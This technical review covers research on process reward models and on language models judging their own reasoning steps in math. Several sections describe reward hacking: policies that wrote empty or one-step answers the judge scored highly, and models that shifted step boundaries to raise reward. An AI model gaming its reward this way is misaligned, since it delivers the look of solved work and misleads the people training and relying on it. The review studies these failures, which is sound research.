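The gains are large, but the results are still poor. On Omni-MATH, the trained judge located the first error in 34% of flawed solutions, up from 19%, and accepted only 48% of correct ones. The original model was also a weak baseline because it had to answer with a single symbol, without reasoning in writing first.

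### Letting the judge reason and vote

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) also uses no known answers, but it lets the model reason before labeling steps. A verifier model writes 16 separate checks of each solution, and the majority verdict on each step becomes that step's label. The researchers then fine-tune a judge on one written check per solution, chosen from those that match the majority on every step.

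In one version of the experiment, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote the solutions, checked them and then learned from the checks. The resulting judge averaged 65.1 on ProcessBench, or 61.8 when it learned from a single check per solution. Gadetsky and colleagues' judge, built from the same model, averaged about 48. The two judges differ in design and training problems, but neither writes out its reasoning when tested, so probably much of the gap comes from the reasoning done while labelling the solutions.

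With a stronger verifier, Qwen3-32B, the average rose to 67.5. When the researchers gave that verifier the correct final answer, the average was 66.4. Rahman and colleagues say the answer biases the verifier, so it passes flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and fails sound steps in solutions that don't. That is plausible, but they seem to have compared 16 checks without the answer to one check with it. A single check without the answer gave 63.9, so providing the answer helped when the number of checks was the same.

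They also labelled 788 steps themselves, without seeing the model's labels. The majority verdict agreed with theirs on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

### What happens when a policy trains against the judge

A common way to test a judge is to have it pick the best of several finished solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write eight solutions to each problem and compared ten judges. Their unsupervised judge picked a correct solution 60.1% of the time. A supervised judge they trained on the human labels in PRM800K, with the same model and solutions, scored 60.0%. The other eight, all trained on human labels or known answers, scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. A perfect judge would have scored 69.1%.

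This shows that the unsupervised judge performs about as well as the others on this task, but the task barely distinguishes between judges. The ten scores are within 0.8 points of each other, although some of the same judges have very different scores on ProcessBench.

Reinforcement learning is a harder test for a judge, because the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Gadetsky and colleagues trained three policies on competition problems from MATH, each with a different reward. The first reward came from a program that checked the final answer. The second was roughly the lowest score that the supervised judge gave to any step, and the third was the same measure from the unsupervised judge. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks.

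| Policy | Known answers | Supervised judge | Unsupervised judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%* | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | Collapsed too early to test | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | Collapsed too early to test | 48.6%* |

The asterisks mark policies that the researchers tested at the last checkpoint before training collapsed. Each collapse was a case of *reward hacking*, in which a policy gains reward by exploiting flaws in the judge instead of reasoning better.

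With the supervised judge, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed after about 30 training steps and began to write empty or nearly empty responses, which the judge rated highly. With the unsupervised judge, it collapsed after about 100 training steps and began to write only the first step of a solution, correctly, and then stop. For example, when asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that there were two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3. The judge scored this response 0.99 out of 1. The two policies specialised in mathematics completed all 532 training steps with the unsupervised judge without collapsing.

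Checking the final answer for 10% of the problems didn't reliably prevent hacking. For the smallest policy, the supervised judge failed sooner with the check than without it.

To find out why the unsupervised judge held up better, Gadetsky and colleagues had it label the PRM800K solutions and trained a new judge on those labels by supervised learning. With this new judge, the policy no longer produced empty responses, but it learned to write the whole solution as one long step. The difference therefore seems to come from the labels and not from training the judge with reinforcement learning. The researchers don't know why the labels help.

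The way the reward combines step scores probably contributed to the one-step solutions. If a solution's reward is its lowest step score, adding another step can lower the reward but not raise it. A judge that checks only whether each step is correct also would not penalize a good first line for leaving the problem unsolved. The earlier proof that n² + n is even had the same kind of gap.

Rahman and colleagues avoided part of this problem by basing the policy's reward on the judge's final verdict on the whole solution, given after it checks the steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when trained on known answers. The judge used in this training explains each verdict and scores 65.7 on ProcessBench, which tests how well it finds errors. Another judge, which gives no explanations, scores higher on ProcessBench (67.5), but the policy trained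 with it averaged only 44.1%.

Both groups used separate models as judge and policy. Gadetsky and colleagues used a judge with 14 billion parameters to train policies with 1.5 or 7 billion. Their method is therefore a form of self-training for judges. It removes the need for labels, but it doesn't show that a policy can reward itself.

### Labelling steps with known answers

A program can check a final answer, but it can't judge whether the reasoning in a line of algebra is sound. The usual way to label a step is therefore to stop the solution after it, have the model finish the solution many times, and count how many of these *rollouts* reach the known answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes a soft label, which is the share of rollouts that succeed, from a hard label, which is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise.

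These labels measure how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, which is not the same as whether the step is correct. In the running example, line 2 wrongly turns x² + 3x = 10 into 2x + 3x = 10. Almost every continuation from there still gives x = 2, the right answer, so line 2 would get a nearly perfect label. A correct step can also get a poor label if the model isn't good enough to finish the solution from there.

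Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, used rollouts to train a judge that reasons about each step before giving a verdict. The judge and the policy start from the same model, Qwen2.5-Instruct, with either 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The researchers, most of them at Meta, first changed what counts as a step. Splitting solutions at blank lines often separates a sentence from the equation it introduces, and neither half makes much sense alone. So they had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, divide correct solutions into chunks that each serve one purpose, and fine-tuned the policy to write this way. The 7-billion-parameter policy then averaged 6.8 steps per solution, down from 9.9, with no change in its accuracy on MATH problems.

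They then collected solutions to about 40,000 problems and ran 16 rollouts after every chunk. They used only problems that the policy solved on some attempts but not others. If it never solved a problem, every rollout would fail and the labels would contain no information about the steps.

To turn success rates into labels, they compared three rules:

- The absolute rule calls a chunk good if any rollout after it succeeds.
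- The ratio rule divides the success rate after the chunk by the rate before it. For the larger model, the chunk is good if the result is above 0.7.
- The effective-reward rule starts with the success rate after the chunk. It then adds 0.8 times the change in the chance that at least one of four attempts would succeed. The chunk is good if the total is above zero.

The table applies the rules to four invented cases.

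| Successful rollouts out of 16, before and after the chunk | Absolute | Ratio | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then 8 | Good | Good | Good |
| 10, then 5 | Good | Bad | Good |
| 10, then 1 | Good | Bad | Bad |
| 10, then 0 | Bad | Bad | Bad |

The absolute rule misses a chunk that nearly ruins the solution. The ratio rule is stricter, but more affected by chance. If the true success rate is 50% both before and after a harmless chunk, the ratio measured with 16 rollouts each time would still be 0.7 or lower about 17% of the time, and the chunk would be labeled "bad".

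During training, the judge is given the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk, but no later chunks. It writes an analysis that ends with "positive" or "negative". The researchers train it with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several outputs for the same prompt. The judge writes four judgements of each chunk, and each gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if not. Training then increases the probability of judgements that scored above the group's average. If all four verdicts are the same, the chunk provides no learning signal. This happened often in early runs, so the researchers adjusted GRPO to keep the judgements varied.

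These are average ProcessBench scores for the 7-billion-parameter judge. The classifier learned from the same labels but outputs a verdict without analysis.

| Labelling rule | Classifier | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 38.9 | 53.8 |
| Ratio | 35.7 | 60.5 |
| Effective reward | 39.7 | 61.9 |

With the ratio rule, a judge trained by reinforcement learning but without written analysis scored 47.9. Reinforcement learning and written analysis therefore each account for about half of the improvement over the classifier. In the smaller model, written analysis added only two points, perhaps because that model reasons less well.

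Balancing the data mattered just as much. More than half of the chunks had "good" labels (56.5% in the smaller model's data), so Xiong and colleagues discarded enough of these to make the two groups equal. Without balancing, the ratio-rule judge also fell to 47.9, because it became too lenient. On GSM8K it accepted 95.5% of correct solutions instead of 80%, but it located the error in only 42.5% of flawed ones instead of 66.5%. Even a modest surplus of good labels can apparently bias a judge towards approval.

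Xiong and colleagues then used the judge to check the policy's work as it wrote. Whenever the judge rejected a chunk, the policy discarded it and tried again, up to five times. Average accuracy on two sets of problems rose from 57.4% to 63.2% with the effective-reward judge. The corresponding classifier reached 61.5%, so the judge led by less than two points, compared with 22 points on ProcessBench.

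They also had the judge choose which of the policy's correct solutions to use for further fine-tuning. This raised the policy's score from 60.1% to 63.0%, compared with 60.9% when they selected solutions by the final answer alone.

This is closer to self-judgement than using a 14-billion-parameter judge to train a smaller policy, because the judge and policy start as the same model. But every label depends on a known answer. Labelling for the larger model took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs, and training the judge took another five days.

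### Rewarding only the final verdict

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a judge can learn to assess steps without step labels in its training data. Their judge reads a complete solution, writes an analysis, labels every step and gives a verdict on the outcome. It gets a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its step labels don't affect the reward, but GRPO reinforces the whole response, including the analysis and those labels. If careful checking of the steps leads to better verdicts, training should make careful checking more common.

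The researchers support this with a lower bound on how much the analysis reveals about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the written analysis Z contains about the true step labels Y, beyond what the model's first reading R gives. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome D after that first reading. H_b(P_e) depends on how often the judge's final verdict is wrong, and is small if errors are rare. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if we knew the true step labels.

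So the analysis must contain information about the steps if the outcome is hard to guess, the judge usually predicts it correctly, and the correctness of the steps largely determines it. The last condition fails for solutions that reach the right answer by luck. If the outcome label records only whether the final answer is correct, the judge is rewarded for approving the solution to x² + 3x = 10, however it labels line 2. The bound also covers only the information in the analysis, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge labels each step correctly.

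Training with this method on only 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. Without special training, GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3. The older o1-mini scored higher than all three, at 87.9.

Fan and colleagues also trained several kinds of judge from one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Judge | Labels | ProcessBench average |
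|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | None | 63.8 |
| SCAN, a classifier | Rollouts | 61.7 |
| ImplicitPRM, a judge without written reasoning | 3,200 outcomes | 26.7 |
| AutoPSV, a judge without written reasoning | 3,200 outcomes | 28.6 |
| AutoPSV | 197,000 outcomes | 45.3 |
| Fan and colleagues' reasoning judge | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |

When trained on the same number of outcome labels, the reasoning judge learned to find errors, but the judges without written reasoning did worse than the untrained model. This fits the drop Xiong and colleagues saw when they removed the written analysis.

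The two groups disagree about whether step labels are worth producing. Xiong and colleagues concluded that step labels teach a judge much more than outcomes do, because their best judge scored 61.9 and RL-Tango, a judge of the same size trained on outcomes, scored 43.9. Fan and colleagues got far higher scores from outcomes alone, but they started with newer models that scored about 60 before any training. Their comparison with rollout labels is also inconclusive, because the judge trained on those labels was a classifier. A fair test would train the same reasoning judge once on rollout labels and once on outcomes.

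## Training a model on its own step judgements

Most of the judges described so far were separate from the model they helped to train, or learned from known answers. Zhang and colleagues came closer to real self-rewarding. After teaching Qwen2.5-Math to compare steps, they had it write solutions, choose between its own candidate steps and train on those choices. They ran three rounds of this, using 2,400 problems in total and none of the answers.

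### The loop

For each problem, the program builds a solution one step at a time.

1. The model reads the problem and the steps chosen so far, and writes six candidates for the next step.
2. The model compares the candidates in pairs. The prompt asks it to consider correctness and helpfulness, explain its choice and name a winner. It has no option to declare a tie.
3. The program counts how many comparisons each candidate wins.
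4. The candidate with the most wins becomes the next step of the solution. It also becomes the preferred half of a training pair, with the candidate that won least often as the rejected half.
5. If all six candidates have the same number of wins, the program deletes the previous step and its training pair, and goes back to that point.

This continues until the solution is finished. DPO then trains the model on the collected pairs, and the resulting model writes and judges in the next round. The first round used 400 problems, the second 800 and the third 1,200.

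The rollback rule in step 5 is odd because six candidates make 15 pairs, and 15 wins can't be shared equally among six. A complete tie is possible only if the model judges every pair twice, in both orders, or if some verdicts are unreadable. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they used both orders. If they did, the rule makes sense, because a judge that always picks the step it reads first would produce a complete tie, and the program would discard its verdicts.

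### One step with four candidates

Take the earlier problem of finding the positive number x for which x² + 3x = 10. Suppose the solution so far consists of that equation, and the model writes four candidates instead of six:

- A: (x + 5)(x − 2) = 0
- B: x² + 3x − 10 = 0
- C: 2x + 3x = 10
- D: x(x + 3) = 10, so x = 10 or x + 3 = 10

Of the four candidate steps, A and B are correct, and A gets further than B. C and D are wrong. The four candidates make six pairs. The table shows how many pairs each candidate wins when the judge always prefers the better step, and when it makes one mistake by preferring C to A.

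| Candidate | Wins, no mistakes | Wins, one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

If the model makes no mistakes in its judgements, the training pair has A as the preferred step and D as the rejected one, and the solution continues from A. If it makes one mistake, A, B and C tie for first place. If the program then happens to pick C, which is false, training will make the model more likely to write C, and every later step of this solution will build on it.

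If the judge had wrongly preferred C to B, A would still have won three comparisons and D none, so the chosen pair would have been the same. Counting wins across all the comparisons therefore protects against some errors, but much less against errors about the best candidate.

### The loss

The training program adjusts the model to reduce the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = −log σ( β [log π_θ(s_b | x, c) − log π_ref(s_b | x, c)] − β [log π_θ(s_w | x, c) − log π_ref(s_w | x, c)] )

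- x is the problem, and c is the list of steps chosen so far.
- s_b is the best candidate for the next step, and s_w is the worst.
- π_θ(s | x, c) is the probability that the model in training gives to step s after x and c.
- π_ref(s | x, c) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy.
- β is a positive number. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
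- log is the natural logarithm.

Before the first update, the model and the reference are identical, so both brackets are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training then raises the probability of the best step from 0.20 to 0.30 and lowers that of the worst from 0.10 to 0.05. The first bracket is log 1.5 = 0.405 and the second is log 0.5 = −0.693, a difference of 1.099. Zhang and colleagues don't report their β. With the common choice of 0.1, the loss falls to −log σ(0.110) = 0.640. Real steps are dozens of words long and have far smaller probabilities, but the loss depends only on the ratio of each step's new probability to its original one.

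The earlier steps c appear only as context, so the loss doesn't penalise the sound lines before an error.

But as with DPO, the loss can fall even when the best step becomes less likely. It would also be 0.640 if the best step's probability fell from 0.20 to 0.10 and the worst step's fell from 0.10 to about 0.017. The step loop lacks the extra term for the winner that Pang and colleagues used.

### What the pairs contain

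The loop makes a pair at every step, even when all six candidates are correct. An older method, Step-DPO, is more selective. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes it as comparing continuations of a correct opening at the point where a solution first goes wrong.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *StepWiser*, provide a small piece of evidence on how often a candidate step is bad enough to reject. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, they sampled 27 usable candidates for the next step of one unfinished solution and had the model finish the solution 16 times from each. The median candidate led to the right answer 94% of the time, and only two candidates led to it half the time or less.

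At that rate, a set of six candidates would include a bad one only about 37% of the time. Otherwise, the best and worst candidates would differ little in their chance of success, and the pair would mostly train the model to match the judge's preferences in wording or pace. The rate comes from one point in one solution, which is weak evidence for a general rate, and Qwen2.5-Math is a weaker model that probably writes more bad steps. Still, it is a reason to doubt that every pair carries information about correctness.

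### What it costs

With w candidates, comparing every pair once takes w(w − 1)/2 judgements per step. Six candidates require 15 judgements, or 30 if the model judges each pair in both orders. Each judgement includes a written explanation.

On MATH problems, the seeded 72-billion-parameter model wrote 8.4 steps per solution on average. A solution of that length takes about 126 judgements and yields about eight training pairs. The original loop of Yuan and colleagues scored four answers three times each, which makes 12 judgements for one pair. The two loops therefore use a similar number of judgements per pair, but the step loop uses about ten times as many per problem.

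If the judge were perfectly consistent, seven comparisons would be enough to find the best and worst of six candidates. The other eight protect against errors in its judgements.

### Results

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on six problem sets: GSM8K, MATH, an English version of Chinese college entrance exam questions (Gaokao 2023), OlympiadBench, and two American competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The table shows average accuracy. In the whole-answer rows, the model scored complete solutions with the rubric from the original loop.

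| Model and method | Untrained | After seeding | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, steps | 36.1% | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 7B, whole answers | 36.1% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| 72B, steps | 48.6% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |
| 72B, whole answers | 48.6% | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |

The conference version that Zhang and colleagues published in July 2025 has the same results as their preprint from March.

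Three rounds of training on step judgements raised the smaller model's average by 4.4 points and the larger one's by 4.7. Whole-answer scoring raised the smaller model's average by 1.2 points and lowered the larger one's by 1.3. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from seeding, the stage that used worked solutions, o1 and human labels. Seeding added 15.2 points to the smaller model's average and 7.3 to the larger one's, although some of this may come from learning to write answers in the expected format.

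These models date from 2024, and their scores are no longer impressive. The 72-billion-parameter model ended at 76.6% on the full MATH set and 23.3% on AIME 2024. By comparison, Qwen3-1.7B gets 72.2% on a 500-problem sample of MATH before the further training described in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b solves 70% of AIME 2025 in a single attempt, according to Xiong, Liu and colleagues. It is unknown whether the loop would help a model that already performs at this level.

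### How solid is the gain?

AIME 2024 scores move in steps of 3.3 points and AMC 2023 scores in steps of 2.5, which implies 30 and 40 problems. Each set counts for a sixth of the average, as much as MATH with its 5,000 test problems. Between seeding and the last round, the larger model solved three more AIME problems and five more AMC problems, which account for about four fifths of its gain in average score. For the smaller model, six more problems across the two sets account for about three fifths of the gain.

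Separating the two small sets from the other four gives the following changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and method | Average change, four larger sets | Average change, AIME and AMC |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, steps | +2.6 | +8.3 |
| 7B, whole answers | +0.9 | +1.7 |
| 72B, steps | +1.3 | +11.3 |
| 72B, whole answers | +0.2 | −4.2 |

On the larger sets, step judgements still come out ahead, but by only 1.1 to 1.7 points.

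The best evidence is the smaller model's rise on MATH from 69.5% to 73.3%. It solved about 190 more problems, too many to explain by chance in the selection of test problems. The baseline gained 1.2 points on the same problems. The larger model gained one point on MATH.

Differences of about a point are hard to interpret in experiments like this. Agnihotri and Kapoor evaluated one of their models twice on the MATH sample and got 74.85% and 73.90%. They treat differences of one or two points as unresolved unless a statistical test excludes zero, and they make no claims from single results on AIME, although they sampled 16 answers to each problem. Zhang and colleagues took one answer per problem and trained each model once. They also list two sets of scores for the seeded 72-billion-parameter model. On the Gaokao questions, it gets 67.3% in one table and 66.2% in another, a larger gap than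 the 0.8-point gain they report on those questions.

The larger model's lead over its baseline also depends on when training stopped. The step method led by 0.7 points after the first round and 0.8 after the second. Its lead grew to 4.8 points after the third, mainly because the baseline's score fell in that round.

Even if the advantage is real, judging smaller units may not be the cause. The two methods differ in at least four other ways:

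- The step judge compares candidates, while the baseline judge gives scores.
- The two judges learned from different seed data.
- The step judge's prompt asks about correctness, and the baseline's general-purpose rubric doesn't.
- The step loop gets several training pairs from each problem, and the baseline gets at most one.

A better control would have the model compare pairs of complete solutions, using seed data of the same quality and the same number of training pairs.

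Zhang and colleagues did not test what happens if the program picks the best and worst steps at random, so part of their gain could come from the training procedure itself and not from the content of the judgements. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which examines rewards based on majority votes, cites several findings that models can gain from spurious rewards or from having seen the test problems. Qwen models in particular have improved after training on random rewards. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore ran a random-reward control with their own method, a form of reinforcement learning. The random reward raised accuracy by 0.65 points, which was not significant, while their judge's reward raised it by 4.65 points.

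### Using the judge while answering

A model can also use its step judgements without training on them. It writes six candidates for each step of a test problem, compares them and continues from the one it judges best. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the 72-billion-parameter model. In the table, "direct" means the model writes one solution, always taking the most probable next word fragment.

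| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH | Gaokao | OlympiadBench | AIME | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded, direct | 92.6 | 76.0 | 66.2 | 41.8 | 13.3 | 45.0 | 55.9 |
| Seeded, search | 94.5 | 79.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 | 16.7 | 52.5 | 58.2 |
| After round 3, direct | 93.7 | 76.6 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 23.3 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| After round 3, search | 94.5 | 79.3 | 68.3 | 43.7 | 23.3 | 65.0 | 62.4 |

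Search raised the seeded model's score on MATH by about 3 points, or 155 problems. This is good evidence that the judge's choices are useful, and it doesn't depend on the small competition sets.

The results with search also make the training look less effective. On GSM8K and MATH, the two largest sets, the seeded model did better with search than the fully trained model did without it. When both models used search, three rounds of training added nothing on GSM8K and 0.2 points on MATH. One explanation is that training taught the model to write directly some of the steps it could already find by searching. That would still be useful, because search requires six candidates and at least 15 judgements for every step of every answer, and the trained model can answer without them.

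The pattern is reversed on the Gaokao questions and OlympiadBench, though the reason isn't clear from the scores. Search made little difference or lowered the score, while training raised it by about 2 points on each.

### The steps got longer

The model chooses where each step ends, and the way it divides its reasoning into steps changed during training. The table compares the seeded models with those after the third round. Zhang and colleagues don't give the unit of length, which is presumably tokens. The last column is the product of the two averages.

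| Model and problems | Steps per solution | Length of a step | Approximate total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72B, GSM8K | 5.9 → 4.9 | 48 → 63 | 281 → 306 |
| 72B, MATH | 8.4 → 5.5 | 61 → 97 | 513 → 535 |
| 72B, OlympiadBench | 10.2 → 5.8 | 95 → 135 | 974 → 774 |
| 7B, MATH | 9.4 → 5.2 | 62 → 113 | 576 → 589 |

On MATH, total length barely changed. The models wrote about as much as before but divided it into fewer, larger pieces.

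Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that the steps are better, so the model needs fewer of them to reach the answer. They also connect it to the judge's preferences. The example with four candidates shows how a judge could come to prefer steps that do more. A and B are both correct, but A does everything B does and then factorises, so a judge that considers helpfulness will prefer A. If the loop keeps rewarding such candidates, the model learns to put more into each step. The judge is told to ignore length, but a longer step often gets further towards the answer.

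Steps grew longer during training, which weakens the claim that the model learns from finer judgements. A MATH step from the larger model covered about 12% of a solution after seeding and 18% after the third round. With longer steps, a rejected step can contain several correct lines before the mistake, a problem that step judgements were supposed to solve.

It is also unclear whether the judge stayed as accurate on the longer steps. Its accuracy barely changed over the three rounds, but Zhang and colleagues measured it each time on the same 500 pairs, which they had built before the loop began. The test therefore doesn't cover the longer steps that the model was judging by the end.

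*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) also found evidence that a model can get worse at checking its own reasoning as it learns to solve problems. After reinforcement learning, models got better at judging their own solutions from the final answer alone, but could get worse at judging them when shown the full reasoning.

In other experiments, changes in step size have ruined the training. In *Stop Summation* (2025), the reward calculation penalised solutions with more steps, and the model eventually wrote each solution as a single step. Rahman and colleagues saw the same outcome when they divided each step's reward by the number of steps, since a solution with one correct step then gets the full reward. When they rewarded the proportion of correct steps instead, the model split simple operations into many trivial ones. Whether steps get longer or shorter depends on the reward formula, and a model that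 sets its own step boundaries will tend to shift them to increase its reward.

Zhang and colleagues' models didn't collapse, and their accuracy rose while their steps grew longer. But three rounds is a short test, and the smaller model used about a fifth fewer steps on MATH in each of the last two rounds. Limiting the length of a step, as Xiong, Liu and colleagues do, is an obvious precaution.

### Step rewards without a judge

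When a step-trained model disappoints, either the judge or the idea of rewarding steps could be at fault. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, removed the model judge and had a program compare each step with a reference solution. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.)

A very small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, was trained on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, whose reference solutions include the intermediate calculations. The model wrote five solutions to each problem, and GRPO increased the probability of those with above-average rewards. The step reward was the proportion of the model's steps whose result matched an expected calculation, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Three other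 versions combined the step and outcome rewards.

| Reward | Accuracy on GSM8K test problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% |
| Steps only | 63.7% |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| 50% steps, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.3% |

Step rewards did 10 points better than outcome rewards, probably because they distinguish between failed attempts. When all five solutions to a problem are wrong, each gets an outcome reward of zero and GRPO has no signal to train on. A step reward can still score an attempt with three correct calculations higher than one with none. This should matter most for weak models, which fail more often.

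The experiment has no repeated runs, and Palandye and colleagues call the differences indicative but not statistically confirmed. The mixture with 10% step reward did worse than either pure reward, which could reflect a real conflict between the rewards, as they suggest, or just variation between runs.

Their summary also says that step rewards produced better reasoning, but their own measurements on 45 test problems contradict this.

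| Measure | No training | Steps only | Outcome only | 90% steps, 10% outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with valid reasoning | 56% | 22% | 40% | 60% |
| Average difference from the reference number of steps | 3.0 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Steps that earn the step reward | 79% | 64% | 77% | 84% |

The model trained only on step rewards got the most answers right, but it had the lowest proportion of valid solutions and drifted furthest from the reference length despite the penalty. It also had the lowest proportion of rewarded steps, even though its training was meant to raise it. With only 45 problems, some of these differences could be noise. Adding a small outcome reward seems to have fixed the reasoning but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, so combining the two rewards may be better for anyone who has to read the solutions.

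The comparison is only partly relevant to self-rewarding. Checking steps against a reference solution avoids the errors a model makes when it judges them, but gives no credit for a valid method with different intermediate results. A reference solution also provides much more outside information than a final answer, so some of the 10 points may come from that information and not from rewarding individual steps. At best, the experiment shows what accurate step rewards can do for a weak model on grade-school problems.

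Results on harder tasks are less favourable. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) summarises an experiment in which process reward models helped greatly on simpler mathematics but reduced performance on complex problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B on problems it usually failed, where partial credit should help most. Training on correct answers alone gave 75.3% on their MATH sample, and adding credit for the proportion of steps before the first error gave 75.7%, which is no clear improvement.

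*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a more serious failure outside mathematics. Its models used software tools to edit videos, and a judge rewarded each turn. After 30 updates, the turn rewards were still rising, but the reward for finished work was falling. The models kept gathering evidence and often stopped without producing a final result. Lowering the weight of the turn rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem, so finer rewards may be most useful early in training.

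*VeriGate* (2026) describes the same trade-off between learned step rewards, which are more informative, and checked final answers, which are harder to exploit.

### What later methods changed

No one seems to have independently replicated Zhang and colleagues' loop. Research on step judgements has continued, but the later methods described here rely on known answers or a separate judge.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues come closest to the original idea because they use the same model to write and judge steps. They add a small set of extra weights that are switched on only for judging, and leave the weights used for writing unchanged. The model accepts or rejects each new step, and after a rejection it tries again from the same point.

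They label the judge's training data using rollouts and known answers, but found that a single step usually changes the model's chance of success too little to measure. With 16 attempts before and 16 after a step, they could detect between 2.3% and 24.0% of the changes, depending on the model and problems. In one solution, the average change was about 5 percentage points, and reliably detecting a change of that size would take about 1,600 attempts before the step and 1,600 after. Xiong and colleagues used 16 attempts per chunk to label the data for the *StepWiser* judge, so many of their labels may have been close to chance, although their chunks were longer than single sentences.

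Xiong, Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how far the chance of success has fallen since the start of the solution. They label the first step at which it is clearly below a set fraction of its starting value "reject". Earlier steps get "accept" if the chance is clearly above that level, and later steps get no label. Further training then rewards the judge when its decisions lead to correct final answers.

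The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition problems. As a control, the researchers also rejected steps at random.

| Writer | One attempt | Random rejection | Trained judge | Majority vote over eight solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 54.5% | 64.6% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 20.9% | 30.5% | 30.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 60.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |

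The judge needed 21% to 40% more text than a single attempt, while the vote needed seven to eight times as much as a single attempt. Random rejection explains none of the gain for two of the models and about a third of it for gpt-oss-20b. The result supports having a model judge its own steps, but only while it is answering.

*Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trains the model that writes the solutions, but doesn't use a judge. It bases each step's reward on the probability the model assigns to the verified answer, given the solution up to that step. This needs one probability calculation per step, which takes much less compute than writing 15 comparisons. The researchers considered using the model's own answer instead of the verified one. The reward would then measure whether the model agrees with itself, and a step could earn it by making the model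 confident in a wrong answer.

Agnihotri and Kapoor train a model without known answers by using a separate judge with 26 billion parameters, about 15 times the model's size. Training on the judge's verdicts on final answers raised accuracy on their MATH sample from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the correct answers. The judge was overconfident on problems that the model usually failed, giving the model's answers an average 28% chance of being right when 17% were. A model judging its own work would probably face the same difficulty, because it is least able to recognise a correct step on the problems it has most to learn from.

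## Teaching a model to detect and correct its own errors

A model that can judge its own steps may still be unable to correct them. Correcting a solution involves four tasks, which the earlier faulty method can illustrate. For x² + 3x = 18, the method replaces x² with 2x, which gives 5x = 18 and so x = 3.6, but the positive solution is 3.

- Noticing: putting 3.6 back into the equation gives 23.76 instead of 18, so something is wrong. This check doesn't show where.
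- Locating: line 2, where 2x replaced x², is the first false line.
- Repairing: the model replaces line 2 with (x + 6)(x − 3) = 0 and continues to x = 3.
- Stopping: the model keeps 3 instead of revising it again, and leaves alone any solution that was right from the start.

The effect on accuracy is easy to calculate, with every term as a percentage of all problems:

final accuracy = first-attempt accuracy + repaired − spoiled

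A model that solves 95% of problems on its first attempt has 19 correct answers for every wrong one, and revision can turn any of them into an error. More accurate models therefore need to be more selective about which answers they revise.

### Why prompting failed in 2023

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested correction by prompting alone. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in its context. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K. GPT-3.5 answered the full test set, and the other models answered a sample of 200 problems.

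| Model | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

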